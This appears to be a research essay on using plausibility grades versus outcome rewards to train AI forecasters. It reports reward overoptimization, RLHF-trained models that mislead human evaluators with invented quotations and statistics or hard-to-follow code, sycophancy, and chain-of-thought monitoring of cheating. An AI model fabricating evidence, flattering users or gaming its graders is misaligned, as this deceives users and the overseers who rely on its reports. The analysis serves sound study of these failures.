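The reply is convincing for long calculations but less so for forecasts. A model can state a probability that a government will fall without writing any reasoning first, so any reasoning it does write need not include the true basis of its estimate. Difficulty also depends on the model. When Boppana and colleagues compared versions of DeepSeek-R1, the probe could predict the largest version's answers earliest, which suggests that stronger models need less written reasoning for the same questions. None of these experiments tested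 forecasts.

Even necessary reasoning can make an answer less accurate, as it did when Gemma followed an altered number to a wrong answer. Accurate answers, meanwhile, often don't need the text. Boppana and colleagues stopped the models' reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence was high, which removed up to 80% of the text on the knowledge questions and left accuracy about the same. A grader would have been marking mostly text that didn't affect whether the answer was right.

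## What happens when the plausibility grade becomes the training reward?

Once developers use grades to choose answers or to train a model, the graders' preferences affect what the model writes. How much accuracy improves depends on how closely the grades track accuracy and on what else earns a high grade.

### Picking the best of sixteen

The simplest way to use a grade is best-of-n sampling. A model writes n chains-of-thought for one question, a grader scores them all, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. To estimate how much accuracy this adds, suppose that grade and accuracy are jointly normal with correlation r. Each then follows a bell curve, and average accuracy rises in a straight line with the grade. If a chain-of-thought's grade is g standard deviations above average, its expected accuracy is r × g standard deviations above average. The expected gain from keeping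 the top-graded one is therefore:

gain in accuracy = r × M(n)

M(n) is the expected highest value among n independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.77 for 16 draws. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses it for the gain from a perfect grader. M(n) never exceeds √(2 ln n), so it grows very slowly as n increases.

The forecasting tournament provides realistic correlations. For single forecasts, readers' ratings correlated .07 with accuracy, and the statistical composite correlated .23. A rationale's rating correlated .62 with its length, measured as the square root of its word count. The table shows the expected changes, in standard deviations.

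| Samples | M(n) | Accuracy, choosing by ratings | Accuracy, choosing by composite | Length, choosing by ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 2.0 |

Choosing among 16 samples by rating would move accuracy from the average to about the 55th percentile, and length to about the 86th. The extra length would not help, since length had almost no correlation with accuracy.

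These figures apply correlations from many people's forecasts on many questions to one model's answers to one question. One model's answers probably vary less, so a gain of 0.12 standard deviations would be a smaller improvement in the Brier score. Luck in the outcomes doesn't distort the estimate, because it lowers the correlation and widens the spread of accuracy in the same proportion.

The straight-line assumption is more doubtful. In the tournament, accuracy rose with the ratings only in the lowest third, whereas best-of-n sampling picks the highest-rated forecast. Suppose instead that forecasts in the lowest third of ratings are all equally poor and the rest are all equally good, with the overall correlation still at .07. The better group is then only 0.064 standard deviations above average in accuracy, and that is all that picking the best of 16 gains, about half the figure in the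 table. Picking the best of four already gains 0.062, and picking the best of a thousand gains no more than the best of 16, although the chosen rationales keep getting longer.

### From choosing answers to changing the model

Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the model, but each round of reinforcement learning updates it, and the next round starts from the updated model. After many rounds, the model may produce text it would almost never have written before the first round.

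Researchers usually measure this change with the KL divergence. For each text that the trained model writes, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to write it than the original model was, and average the results. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.84 for 16 samples. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that a KL divergence of K can raise the average of a normally distributed score by at most √(2K) standard deviations. If grade and accuracy are jointly normal and training raises the grade as efficiently as possible, then:

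gain in accuracy = r × √(2K)

The model has to change four times as much by this measure to double the gain. Under these assumptions, accuracy never falls, because the correlation stays the same however much the model changes.

The correlation may not hold in real training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) defines r on the outputs of the starting model, the only outputs available before training. For example, raters may prefer longer rationales because people who write more have usually found more facts. Length stops being a sign of research once a model has learned to write at length whether or not it has found anything.

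### When the true score starts to fall

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far developers can optimize a model against an imperfect reward before doing harm. Human judgments were too expensive to collect on the scale the researchers needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses. They then optimized a language model against each of the smaller reward models and tracked the gold score.

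The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller reward model's score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly it wears off. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 samples per question, then tested it with up to 60,000.

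Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. In the jointly normal case, β is zero and α is about 1.41 × r. A weak correlation may therefore be worse than it looks, because if two grades have the same β, their peak gains are proportional to r². The peak gain from choosing by the tournament's composite could then be about eleven times the peak gain from choosing by the ratings. Accuracy would also begin to fall sooner with the weaker grade.

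Random error in the grades can't explain the fall. Suppose that a grade is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normal. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of grade then brings, on average, a fixed fraction of a point of true score:

variance of true score / (variance of true score + variance of noise)

This fraction equals r². For r = .07 it is half a percent, which is small but still positive, so selecting harder would waste effort without lowering the true score. The true score would fall only if something else were involved, such as noise that is far from normal or a feature that earns a high grade but does harm when overdone. For example, a few extra facts may improve a forecast, but a model with no relevant facts left to add can keep its grade up by adding irrelevant or invented ones.

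More training data and larger reward models raised the gold score. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Later researchers have found similar limits with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted those results too, with GPT-4's preferences used as the gold score. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length, and correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimization. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) analyzes selection in which a higher grade makes an answer more likely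 to be chosen but doesn't guarantee it. With an imperfect reward model, stronger selection helps only up to a point, after which the error in the grades outweighs the gain.

Aouad and colleagues worked out how the limit depends on the amount of training data. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M responses and contains no information about any others, so a policy trained on it can do no better than find the best of those. The largest possible gain is therefore roughly proportional to:

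√(the smaller of ln M and K)

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, smaller reward models and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. They compare optimizing a reward to "choosing from a sequence of IID Gaussian random variables", meaning independent draws from the same bell curve. This supports using the best-of-n calculation as a rough guide to training. It also means that adding data soon brings diminishing returns. When data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion.

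In these experiments, the gold model supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so more data made the reward model a better guide to what the researchers wanted. More plausibility grades would only make a reward model better at predicting what the graders find convincing, and would not correct any mistake they share.

### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between human approval and correctness in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model using a reward that imitates human judgments. They applied it to programming problems and questions about long passages, both of which had known answers.

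For each reading question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on people's evaluations of such arguments, and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' responses. For programming, the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because they had seen that people usually judged a program by running a few simple tests. This reward had a .59 correlation with human judgments, almost as high as the correlation between two people's judgments (.63).

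People then judged work the models had produced before and after training, without knowing which version they were seeing. They had three minutes for a reading question and ten for a program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Judgments that were wrong, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
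| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. The last column covers only problems that both versions got wrong, so acceptance rose there because the wrong answers became more convincing. On the reading questions with the first reward, people's judgments after training were less accurate than chance.

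When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness instead, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often. The imperfect reward therefore probably caused the problem, rather than some general effect of reinforcement learning.

Some of the arguments that convinced people used statistics rather than stories. On a question about funding open-access journals, the original model argued for the wrong answer with a loose causal account of how publishers would save money and attract more authors. The trained model argued for the same answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. If graders look for base rates, a model could likewise learn to make them up, particularly if nobody checks the source.

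The reward did not always favor clear writing either. The trained programming model wrote programs with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. People could not follow the code, so they relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, a wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the original model's program passed 58.3%.

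The conditions made it easier for the models to mislead people. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), too much to read carefully in three minutes, so people had to rely on the model's argument. The models had about 7 billion parameters and are now old. A grader with more time or a capable AI assistant might catch more errors, though extra time would help less with a forecast that nobody can check yet.

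Rewarding approval can also train a model to match the evaluator's prior. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position* how training on human preferences can make a model sycophantic, shifting its answers toward the user's beliefs even when those are wrong. They note that the problem has affected widely used products, and that OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o in 2025 after users complained that it was too sycophantic.

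A sycophantic answer can look reasonable on its own. Pres and colleagues propose training on groups of answers instead, such as answers to the same question from users with opposite opinions, and penalizing the model if its conclusion changes. That would catch a model that predicts the government's fall only to people who dislike the government, but it wouldn't show whether a consistent forecast was accurate. Pres and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment in which training for consistency made sycophancy worse.

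### The cost of legible reasoning

Rewarding only correct answers can make reasoning hard to read. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family this way on school-level mathematics. The model became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and they later became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

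Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train for accuracy and legibility together. A much smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The larger model, the prover, earned a reward in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier rated as likely correct, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that got the same rating. The researchers retrained the verifier in each round on solutions from earlier rounds, so it had to learn to detect the sneaky prover's wrong solutions.

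By the end, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the original model's, and the solutions were more often correct. They were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correct answers, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, report 60% accuracy with the game and 80% without it.

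The prover's reward in this game depended partly on known answers, but Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding it only for convincing the verifier, which is much closer to a pure plausibility grade. They ended each round once accuracy dropped below 20%, then retrained the verifier on a mixture of right and wrong solutions and started again. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, and some of the larger ones eventually withstood a full 8,000 training steps. However, in a small pilot study with design flaws, people became no better at judging the solutions. Each new verifier also still learned from solutions that the researchers had checked against an answer key, which forecasters don't have until the event happens.

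The legibility tax may be avoidable if one model solves the problem and another explains the solution. Kim and Lee trained a "translator" to rewrite a solver's work for a small verifier while keeping the solver's answer. On school-level mathematics problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for the prover in their version of the original game. They didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They note that their prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which may have caused part of its loss in accuracy.

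A translation can make an answer easier to check, but it doesn't record how the solver found the answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same answer, which is a much weaker requirement than being faithful to the solver's reasoning.

Illegible reasoning also appears outside school mathematics. The online discussion *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3* quotes a study finding that every reasoning model trained on outcomes, apart from Claude, often wrote illegible chains-of-thought. DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ scored highest for illegibility. More recently, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5's reasoning text as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of its earlier models.

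### What the laboratories say about grading chains-of-thought

Developers could respond by rewarding clearer chains-of-thought, but leading laboratories have become wary of doing so. In 2025 OpenAI recommended "against applying strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs" of frontier reasoning models, as quoted in thezvi's *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Such pressure can make the written reasoning less informative about what the model is doing. OpenAI values this text for oversight, and had found that a monitor reading an agent's chain-of-thought was very successful at flagging attempts to cheat on programming tests. In its 2026 safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that preserving this kind of monitoring was a core goal of its research program.

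Anthropic has disclosed several accidental departures from this practice. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed about 8% of chains-of-thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic wrote in its risk report on Mythos Preview that errors in its training and other processes probably posed no significant safety risk at that level of capability, but that more capable models would require greater rigor. According to the investment platform Webull, Anthropic later estimated that similar leaks affected at least 2.7% of training episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and said that new controls should bring the figure below 0.1%.

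These percentages measure how often the reward function had access to the models' reasoning. They don't show how much the leaks changed that reasoning, or whether the reward favored plausible text.

The laboratories are mainly concerned with detecting misbehavior, rather than with whether a plausibility reward makes forecasts less accurate. But their caution applies to any strong reward computed from the chain-of-thought, including process rewards that improve accuracy, as OpenAI's did on mathematics problems in 2023. A laboratory can follow the 2025 recommendation and still reward the explanation in the final answer for sounding convincing. That reward may also affect the chain-of-thought to some extent, because the same model writes both.

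### The case for using the grade anyway

A weak positive correlation is still useful. Assuming a straight-line relationship, using the tournament ratings to choose the best of 16 rationales would improve accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, though it would take some extra computing and grading. In the later set of forecasts, where raters judged how much each rationale helped them, the correlation was .19 and the gain would be 0.34. The straight-line assumption is more reasonable there because those ratings were informative throughout their range. Gao's curves also rise at first, so a developer who stops early can keep the benefit.

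Developers can also select less aggressively by discarding the lowest-rated third of the samples and choosing at random from the rest. This makes sense if the grade identifies bad reasoning but can't separate the good from the excellent, as the tournament ratings suggest. In the earlier example with two levels of accuracy, this gains the same 0.064 standard deviations as picking the best of 16. The average length rises by 0.34 standard deviations instead of 1.1, because developers are no longer selecting for the very highest grades.

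Readable reasoning also has benefits that an accuracy score doesn't capture. A doctor who can follow a model's diagnosis may notice that it relies on the wrong clinic's base rate, and a forecaster can take one useful fact from a rationale while rejecting its conclusion. Nobody can use the unintelligible solutions from Kirchner's first experiment this way, even when their answers are right. Some loss of accuracy may be acceptable for these uses if the text helps readers find errors, but Wen's experiment shows that rewarding approval can make errors harder to find.

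Stopping early also requires knowing when accuracy has peaked. In Gao's experiments, the reward model's score kept rising after the gold score began to fall, so a developer who watched only the grades would have thought the model was still improving. To find the peak, developers need at least some questions whose outcomes they can check.

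## Does rewarding outcomes produce more accurate reasoning?

Developers with enough questions with known outcomes to check a plausibility grade could instead drop the grade and reward the model for accurate forecasts. The model writes its reasoning and a probability, and the reward depends only on the probability and whether the event happened.

### Why honest probabilities earn the most

A reward for outcomes should be highest, on average, when the model states the probability that its evidence supports. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper. The Brier score, for which lower is better, is strictly proper because its expected value, p(1 − p) + (f − p)², is lowest when the forecast f equals the true probability p. If an event has a 10% chance, raising the forecast very slightly above 10% worsens the score a little in the nine cases out of ten where the event doesn't happen and improves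 it about nine times as much in the one case where it does, so the average score doesn't improve.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast f and the outcome, the expected penalty for an event with probability p would be p + (1 − 2p)f. When p = 10%, that rises with f, so the best policy would be to forecast 0%.

A proper score evaluates only the model's final number, not the reasoning behind it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes outcome training with GRPO as giving every token in a response the same credit. Training therefore rewards or penalizes a well-chosen base rate and a fallacy together when they appear in the same response, and it can learn to favor one over the other only across many responses.

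### A small model trained on a prediction market

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 this way. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet real money on events, and for each one picked a random date when betting was open. The model received news headlines from before that date, reasoned, and gave a probability. Its reward was the negative Brier score. Later runs added 100,000 automatically generated questions.

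The test used 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. Calibration error in the table is the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. An unreadable answer scored 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 14B model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training with modified GRPO | 0.192 | 0.054 |
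| After training with ReMax, combining seven predictions | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 39% of the gap between the original model and the market, and the small trained model outperformed o1, which was probably at least ten times larger. The trained model's forecasts also contained information that market prices did not. In a simulation, using the forecasts to bet one share on every question made $52 on an outlay of $433. Almost all the profit came from questions the market priced between 40% and 60%. When market prices indicated high confidence, the model's bets against them did no better than chance.

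The reward in the larger runs depended on the model's text as well as the outcome. An automated scorer deducted points for gibberish, stray text in other languages and a missing explanation, and could add points for the quality of the explanation. Turtel and colleagues added these guardrails because the model's text had started to break down, with sentences that trailed off or switched between English and Chinese.

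### Why the probabilities drifted to 0% and 100%

When the model was trained with standard GRPO and no guardrails, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, the model reasoned that this was very unlikely and gave a probability of 0.000. It gave another event a probability of 1, with the caveat "unless I'm missing something".

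The cause is that GRPO divides each reward by the standard deviation of its group. Suppose that an event has a 10% chance and that the model's sampled forecasts cluster around 10%. When the event doesn't happen, the forecasts get nearly identical scores. When it does happen, their scores differ about nine times as much. Without the division, these larger differences would offset the rarity of the event, making 10% the best answer. The division makes the two spreads equal, so the model gets nine updates toward lower forecasts for every equally strong update toward higher ones.

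Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derived the probability that training aims at once this division is in place. For a yes-or-no event with closely clustered forecasts, their formula reduces to:

odds aimed at = true odds × odds currently forecast

If a model's honest estimate is 10%, its odds are 1 to 9, and training pulls it toward odds of 1 to 81, or about 1.2%. Once the estimate reaches 1.2%, the target is lower still. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the probabilities or shift probability from one outcome to another.

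The remedy is to subtract the group's average reward and skip the division. When Turtel and colleagues did this, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%. It was 13.1% in the larger run with guardrails. Ye and colleagues trained the same model with and without the division. They found that the division steadily worsened the probabilities but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct, so a developer who only counted right answers would have missed the problem.

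### Learning to search as well as to judge

Turtel's model was given headlines, while Ye and colleagues trained a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, to find its own evidence by searching a news archive, reading articles and running calculations. The model forecast 1,028 events, most of them on several dates, for a total of 3,965 tasks. For each forecast, it could search only articles published by that date. The reward was the negative Brier score, plus penalties for badly formatted answers and invalid tool calls, and did not depend on how the reasoning read.

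The test events were from March to May 2026. Many had more than two possible outcomes, so these scores use the original scale from 0 to 2. Training improved the model's score on the Forecast-Dojo benchmark from 0.731 to 0.626 and raised the share of correct top choices from 41.6% to 50.5%. On the FutureX benchmark, the score improved from 0.612 to 0.528. With the same tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.624 on Forecast-Dojo and 0.497 on FutureX. The trained model was still less accurate than the crowd of human forecasters on Forecast-Dojo. On average (geometric mean), it gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd did, up from about half before training.

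To find out what had improved, Ye and colleagues saved the articles the model found before and after training, then had several models forecast from each set without searching. They also had each model forecast with no articles.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
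| GLM-4.5-Air, after training | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |

Every model did slightly better with the articles the trained model found, so training had made it better at searching. Training improved its ability to turn evidence into probabilities even more. Given identical articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06.

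More than half of that advantage, 0.035, remained when the models had no articles to read. Without articles, the untrained model scored worse than the 0.771 for spreading the probability evenly over the options, and training brought it to about that level. The model may have learned better base rates, or it may only have stopped being overconfident when it knew little. The remaining 0.024 or so is the best evidence here that outcome rewards improved reasoning from evidence. The gain is real but modest, and neither team checked whether the written arguments had become sounder.

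The benefits of training on outcomes don't always carry over to new conditions. OpenForecaster, an earlier method that rewards forecasts made from a fixed set of articles, helped GLM-4.5-Air on FutureX but worsened its score on Forecast-Dojo from 0.731 to 0.765 (lower is better). The trained model searched and read less than the original, probably because its training never rewarded looking for evidence.

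### How close AI forecasters are to professionals

The best AI forecasters are now about level with professional ones. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). They had won by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still took the top four places in the summer ranking. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result from a benchmark that compares models with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records).

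These contests compare finished systems, however their developers trained them, so they don't show how much of the progress came from outcome rewards.

### How many outcomes does it take?

Outcomes are a noisy reward. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and two models forecast it, one saying 10% and the other 20%. If the event doesn't happen, the first scores 0.01 and the second 0.04, so the better forecast wins by 0.03. If it happens, the scores are 0.81 and 0.64, and the better forecast loses by 0.17. Its average advantage is:

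0.9 × 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.01

The standard deviation of the difference is 0.20 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.06, six times the advantage. Over n independent questions of this kind, the standard error of the average is 0.06/√n. For the advantage to equal two standard errors, √n must be 12, so the comparison needs 144 questions. Even then it would miss the difference about half the time, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 290. In general the number of questions for two standard errors is:

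n = 16 × p(1 − p) / (f − p)²

Halving the error in the forecast quadruples the number, so telling 10% from 15% takes 576 questions and telling 10% from 12% takes 3,600.

Learning from too few outcomes can reward a model for overconfident forecasts. If an event has a 10% chance of happening, a forecast of 0% gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 10% nine times out of ten on average, by 0.01 each time, but a worse one by 0.19 the other time. With only five such events to learn from, there is a 59% chance that none of them happens, which makes 0% look perfect. Turtel and colleagues found a related problem when they repeated questions. Their model memorized the results, so they let it see each question only once.

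All 10,000 questions give feedback on a general habit, such as never saying 0% without very good grounds, but only a handful give feedback on how often coalition governments collapse. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US presidential elections, which happen once every four years. At that rate, 144 of them would take 576 years. Elections elsewhere help only to the extent that they resemble American ones. Outcomes also tend to move together, so a model trained on economic indicators during a boom may do badly in a recession, however many indicators it has seen.

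More outcomes reduce the noise, but the delay is harder to avoid. Developers can train on events that have already happened, but only if the results weren't in the model's original training data, which rules out most of history for a recent model. Ye trained a model only on events that came after its release. Archived material supplied with a question can also reveal the answer. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, distinguish these leaks from leaks through what the model learned in its original training. Turtel and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to find headlines that revealed later events and removed the affected questions from the test. Forecasting from several dates, as Ye's model did, provides more practice per event, but the forecasts for an event are all graded against the same outcome, so chance affects them all together. None of these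 methods helps with questions that take twenty years to resolve.

Lee and colleagues suggest using market prices as an additional reward, since a price is available on the day of the forecast. A price is also much less noisy than a single outcome. If the true chance is 10% and the market price is 15%, the price's squared error is 0.0025, whereas a single outcome of 0 or 1 misses the true chance by an average squared error of 0.09. If the market is always five points too high, it therefore takes more than 36 similar events for their average outcome to be a better guide than the price. But a model rewarded only for matching the market would have trouble beating it and would learn its mistakes. Danny Halawi and colleagues combined prices and outcomes in 2024. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, they counted any forecast from 60% to 75% as correct.

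### Right answers from wrong steps

Lee and colleagues also worry that a forecasting model can earn rewards without reasoning properly, by being confident and lucky. In mathematics and programming, by contrast, they consider it nearly impossible to get the right answer without sound steps. Tests on mathematics don't fully support that claim.

In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues trained two versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on school-level word problems. The process version learned from complete solutions written by people, while the outcome version learned from its own solutions that reached the right final answer. People then checked solutions with right answers for errors in reasoning.

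| Training | Wrong final answers | Reasoning errors among right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome, with a reward model choosing among 96 solutions | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process, with a reward model choosing among 96 solutions | 14.8% | 4.4% |

The two kinds of training produced similar final answers, but outcome training led to more faulty reasoning behind those answers. The size of the difference is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The 12.4% figure could be as low as 2.1% if both annotators had to find an error, or as high as 22.8% if only one did.

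The reward model in both of the lower rows learned only from final answers, yet its ratings of individual steps agreed with people's labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognize a correct step than to work out the final answer. When they used this reward model to train the outcome version, reasoning errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. Information about outcomes can therefore improve the steps, at least where a faulty step usually leads to a wrong answer. This may not hold in forecasting, where a sound argument and a bad one may both produce a forecast of 20%, and the event may then happen anyway.

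*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) gives the full account of OpenAI's comparison, which tested reward models on harder problems. The researchers paid people to label 800,000 steps, trained a process reward model on those labels and an outcome reward model on final answers, and had each choose the best of many solutions. The process model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. On recent science and mathematics exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model. OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax" because the method it considered safer also performed better.

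The large reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that varied only the kind of label, using the large process model to label steps. Process labels again produced the better reward model. Labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from the large model than from an answer key, because grading with the key also credited solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

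This result favors process rewards, but it is weak support for grading plausibility. The labelers checked mathematics, where a step is usually right or wrong. The researchers also used the answer key to find solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, and sent those to the labelers. In the smaller experiment, choosing these convincing failures made each label about 2.6 times as useful. Nobody can pick out convincing failures among forecasts until the events resolve. Lightman and colleagues also used the rewards only to choose among solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

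Since then, outcome rewards have become a standard way to train reasoning models on problems with checkable answers. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* (2025) also questions whether process labels have any inherent advantage. Its main theorem is that, if the training data covers enough of what the model might do, learning from outcomes needs more data than learning from steps by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. If that factor were the square of the number of steps, a hundred-step solution could need 10,000 times as much data. The paper also proves that, when developers can check answers or have the model continue from any point, they can calculate an optimal process reward from outcomes alone, much as Math-Shepherd scores a step by how often its continuations succeed. Neither result implies that a model trained on outcomes will write sound steps.

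### People who answer for outcomes

Psychologists have long studied a similar choice in people, who can be asked to justify how they made a decision (process accountability) or judged only on its results (outcome accountability). Most earlier research favored process accountability. Simonson and Staw found in 1992 that outcome accountability made people more likely to stick with a failing investment, and other studies linked it to less careful thinking. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a batter, which adds pressure but no guidance.

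These experiments mostly lasted one session and used stable tasks, such as judging other people's attitudes, so participants had little chance to learn from results. The Good Judgment Project ran a much longer one in the last season of the IARPA tournament, with 1,850 forecasters, up to 137 questions and ten months of feedback. All the forecasters in the main comparison took the CHAMPS KNOW training, and the project randomly assigned them to one of three rules:

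- Outcome: only their Brier scores counted.
- Process: only the quality of their forecasting process counted. Half of this score came from habits that had gone with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating often. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of their rationales, apparently the same ratings that Karvetski and colleagues later analyzed.
- Hybrid: both counted equally.

The project averaged the forecasts in each group and scored the averages on the scale from 0 to 2. It also recorded how often people changed their own forecasts after reading a rationale.

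| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readers who changed their forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

Forecasters judged on process wrote the most persuasive rationales and made the least accurate forecasts. Individually, they were only slightly less accurate (by 0.018) than those judged on outcomes, and on a second measure of accuracy the difference could have been due to chance. The gap appeared only on later questions, which suggests that the outcome group was learning from its results.

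When people changed their forecasts after reading a rationale, they moved in the right direction 85% of the time, and by similar amounts whichever group had written it. Rewarding process therefore made rationales more convincing, but the changes they prompted were about as useful as before. A team that shares its reasoning might benefit from rewarding process even if the writers' own forecasts are a little worse.

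In all three groups, people who reported using the CHAMPS KNOW guidelines more often were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them did worst. Good forecasters may use the guidelines because they are already thinking carefully, in which case rewarding people for using them would increase their use without making people think more carefully. The groups also differed in feedback. The outcome group got its accuracy scores as questions resolved, while the process group got a full breakdown only after the season. Some of the outcome group's advantage may come from that information rather than from the incentive. The difference between information and incentive matters less for a model in training, where the reward is the feedback.

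A model trained on thousands of scored questions is more like the tournament's participants than a volunteer in a one-hour experiment. The hybrid group may be the most useful precedent. Its members were individually about as accurate as those judged on outcomes alone, and their rationales were nearly as persuasive as the process group's. Lee and colleagues propose a similar approach for models, combining an outcome reward with an LLM judge's grade for the reasoning. Turtel's guardrails include a small version of this, but the team enlarged the training data when it added them, so the results don't show what the grade contributed.

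## Can reasoning be scored by rules checked against outcomes?

Researchers can use outcomes to fit a grading rule instead of training the model directly. The research on clinical and statistical prediction found that people are better at collecting information than at combining it, which suggests dividing the work. A person or an LLM judge reads each rationale and codes specific features, such as whether it includes a base rate or describes an outcome as certain. A formula then combines the codes, using weights fitted to some resolved forecasts and tested on others. The composite of sixty patterns from the forecasting tournament worked this way. Once the weights are fixed, the rule can score a new rationale before the outcome is known.

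Suppose a grader reads two rationales about whether a government will fall before spring, and scores each from 0 to 2 for length and for overconfidence. The first is long and full of facts, describes the government's survival as certain, and concludes with a 1% chance that it will fall. The second briefly notes that governments in this position fall about 15% of the time, and concludes with a 15% chance.

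| Rule | Long and certain | Short and cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × length − 1 × overconfidence | 6 − 2 = 4 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
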